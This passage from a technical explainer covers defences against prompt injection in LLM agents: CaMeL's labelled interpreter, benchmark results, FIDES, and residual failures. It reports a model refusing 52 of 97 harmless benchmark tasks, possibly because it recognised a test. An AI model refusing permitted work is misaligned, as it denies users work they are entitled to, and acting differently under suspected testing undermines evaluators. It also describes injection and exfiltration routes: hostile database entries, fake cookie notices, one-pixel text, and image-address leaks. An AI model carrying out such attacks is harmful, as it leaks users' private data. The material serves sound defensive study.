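1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It doesn't see Ana's message.
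2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. At `ask_reader`, a separate model without tools reads the message and returns a title.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The title comes from Ana's message, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. The document carries the list of people who have access to it.
5. Before `send_mail` runs, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might require a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the attachment. If the call fails the check, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

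If the message also asks for every contract to go to an outside address, nothing happens, because the program has no line that sends them there. If hostile text makes the reading model return "Salaries" as the title, the program opens the salary list, but the policy stops the list from reaching Ana.

DeepMind's example shows why the labels are necessary. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the notes of a meeting contain the document's name and Bob's address. In Willison's original dual LLM design, hostile text in the notes could make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the planning model would send the document there without detecting the change. In CaMeL, the address is labeled untrusted because it came from the notes, so the policy can require the user's approval.

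These labels serve a similar purpose to the capabilities Hardy recommended for the confused deputy problem, because CaMeL keeps a record of where each value came from until the value is used.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat program Slack, and 35 attacker goals. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, and found that most either greatly reduced usefulness or were insecure.

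CaMeL reduces some models' usefulness much more than others'. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the AgentDojo tools among several specialised agents under a coordinating agent, and ran each agent with and without CaMeL. They tried 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL |
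|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have recognised a security test. On the tasks Fable 5 accepted, CaMeL reduced its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. Stronger models sometimes lose more. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced Fable 5's score from 88.4% to 67.0% but GPT-5.5's only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

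Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after reading something. An ordinary agent can add the step at that point, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL reduced its usefulness by 13 points. The table doesn't show that CaMeL is unnecessary, because it covers only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, and CaMeL's restriction on the program doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so the table shows the effect of the fixed program alone.

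Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both followed their programs, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

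The fix resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another an instruction and, separately, a set of values that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this change, no attack succeeded on any model, but the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 fell again, to 66.0% and 24.7% respectively.

Fixed plans are even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had to cover windows, pop-ups and buttons that the planner couldn't see. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The large commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

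### Labels in later systems

Other systems use labels without fixing the whole program in advance. The simplest version marks the agent's entire conversation as untrusted once the agent reads one untrusted message, and disables the riskier tools. The mail assistant would lose those tools at the start of almost every task.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of this. It keeps a tool's result out of the conversation only if the result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential, so the planning model can still read a trusted document directly and use it to choose the next action. The model can also inspect a hidden value through an answer in a restricted format, as in the map-reduce pattern.

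Labels for confidentiality can list a value's permitted readers. When the agent combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

If the user and Ana may read the contract, and the user and Ben may read the budget, only the user may read a summary of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy that lets an agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This policy would block the contract leak even if no one recognised the email as hostile.

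Microsoft released FIDES on May 20, 2026, as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), every piece of content carries two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other as public or private, and these labels pass automatically through tool calls. Microsoft has also described prototypes for its coding assistant and for MCP. In one of its scenarios, a stranger attacks through GitHub's MCP server by writing a public report with instructions for the agent to post private information as a comment.

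When labels are built into a toolkit, each team doesn't have to write its own interpreter, but it still has to decide which sources to trust and who should be allowed to read what.

### Failures within the permitted actions

Even if an interpreter blocks every forbidden call, hostile text can still cause harm through permitted calls, so the FMEA table needs rows for these failures too.

**False facts.** Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Ana a supplier's bank details from the latest invoice, which is a forgery containing the attacker's account number. The recipient is correct, Ana is allowed to read the invoice, and the program does exactly what the user asked, but Ana pays the attacker. The interpreter has labelled the number as untrusted, so a policy could block it. But most useful replies contain something from someone else's message, so a policy that blocked all untrusted content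 would block most useful replies too.

**False observations.** Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their agent's plan, like most browsing plans, included a step for finding and dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's website. Fixing the plan in advance did not prevent this, because the agent was following its plan. A policy on clicks would not have helped much either, because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

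Policies can be wrong or too broad. A rule that lets the assistant write freely to colleagues allows the false payment request. A rule that trusts everything in the document store becomes wrong when the company starts sharing files with contractors. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can.

**Users who approve everything.** Suppose the assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is hostile. The user will see a hostile request about once every 100 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. CaMeL's designers also warn about approval fatigue. Labels can reduce the number of requests, since the assistant doesn't have to ask about calls the policy already allows.

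**Errors in the interpreter.** Labels can go missing when untrusted text affects a value indirectly:

```
approved = False
if "already approved" in message:
    approved = True
```

The message's author decides whether `approved` is true or false. But if the phrase is absent, the second assignment never runs, and `approved` keeps the label it received on the first line. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can treat such a value as trusted, and that their own version inherits the problem.

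### Actions and channels missing from the list

All of these designs depend on a correct list of what the agent can do and how data can get in and out. In 2025, the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, through a web page with instructions in type one pixel high. According to Willison, the instructions made the tool collect passwords and code from the user's project and then direct a second agent, which controls a browser, to open the attacker's site. Someone who listed only the coding agent's own network connections would have missed this way for data to get out.

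A list of the ways untrusted text can enter a system may also be incomplete. CaMeL's planning model never reads mail, but it reads the descriptions of its tools, which CaMeL treats as trusted. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that these descriptions can influence an agent before it has used any tool. A hostile description from a tool's supplier would reach the one model that CaMeL is meant to keep away from untrusted text. The user can also let hostile text in by copying part of a web page into a request.

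If the list of exits is incomplete, data can leave through one that no policy covers, such as the remote image. Suppose the mail assistant uses CaMeL, with policies only for its tools, and the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The program gives all the new messages to the reading model and displays the result. One message contains next year's prices, and another contains hostile text that makes the reading model put those prices into the address of an image. The program runs as written, and no policy blocks it because the user is allowed to read every message. When the user's screen loads the image, the request sends the prices to the outsider. To prevent this, the team has to treat displaying an answer as an action and count any server that the display contacts as a recipient.

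An ordinary agent can have a long list of actions. Cui counted an average of 367 sensitive operations in each project that contained any. Cui reproduced the behaviour of 22 of them and found that 20 had adequate safeguards under the conditions tested. Agents can also gain tools while running, through plug-ins and remote servers, so a list made from the code may already be incomplete when the agent starts.

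The protection a list gives depends on where the team enforces it. If every call must pass through a tool runner that blocks anything it doesn't recognise, a tool the team forgot to list won't work, and a user will probably complain. Nobody complains about a forgotten channel that bypasses the tool runner, because it still works. The team can reduce this risk by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that permits only the network connections on its list. For the mail assistant, the sandbox would stop a browser agent from opening an unknown site, but the user's laptop is outside the sandbox and would still load the image.
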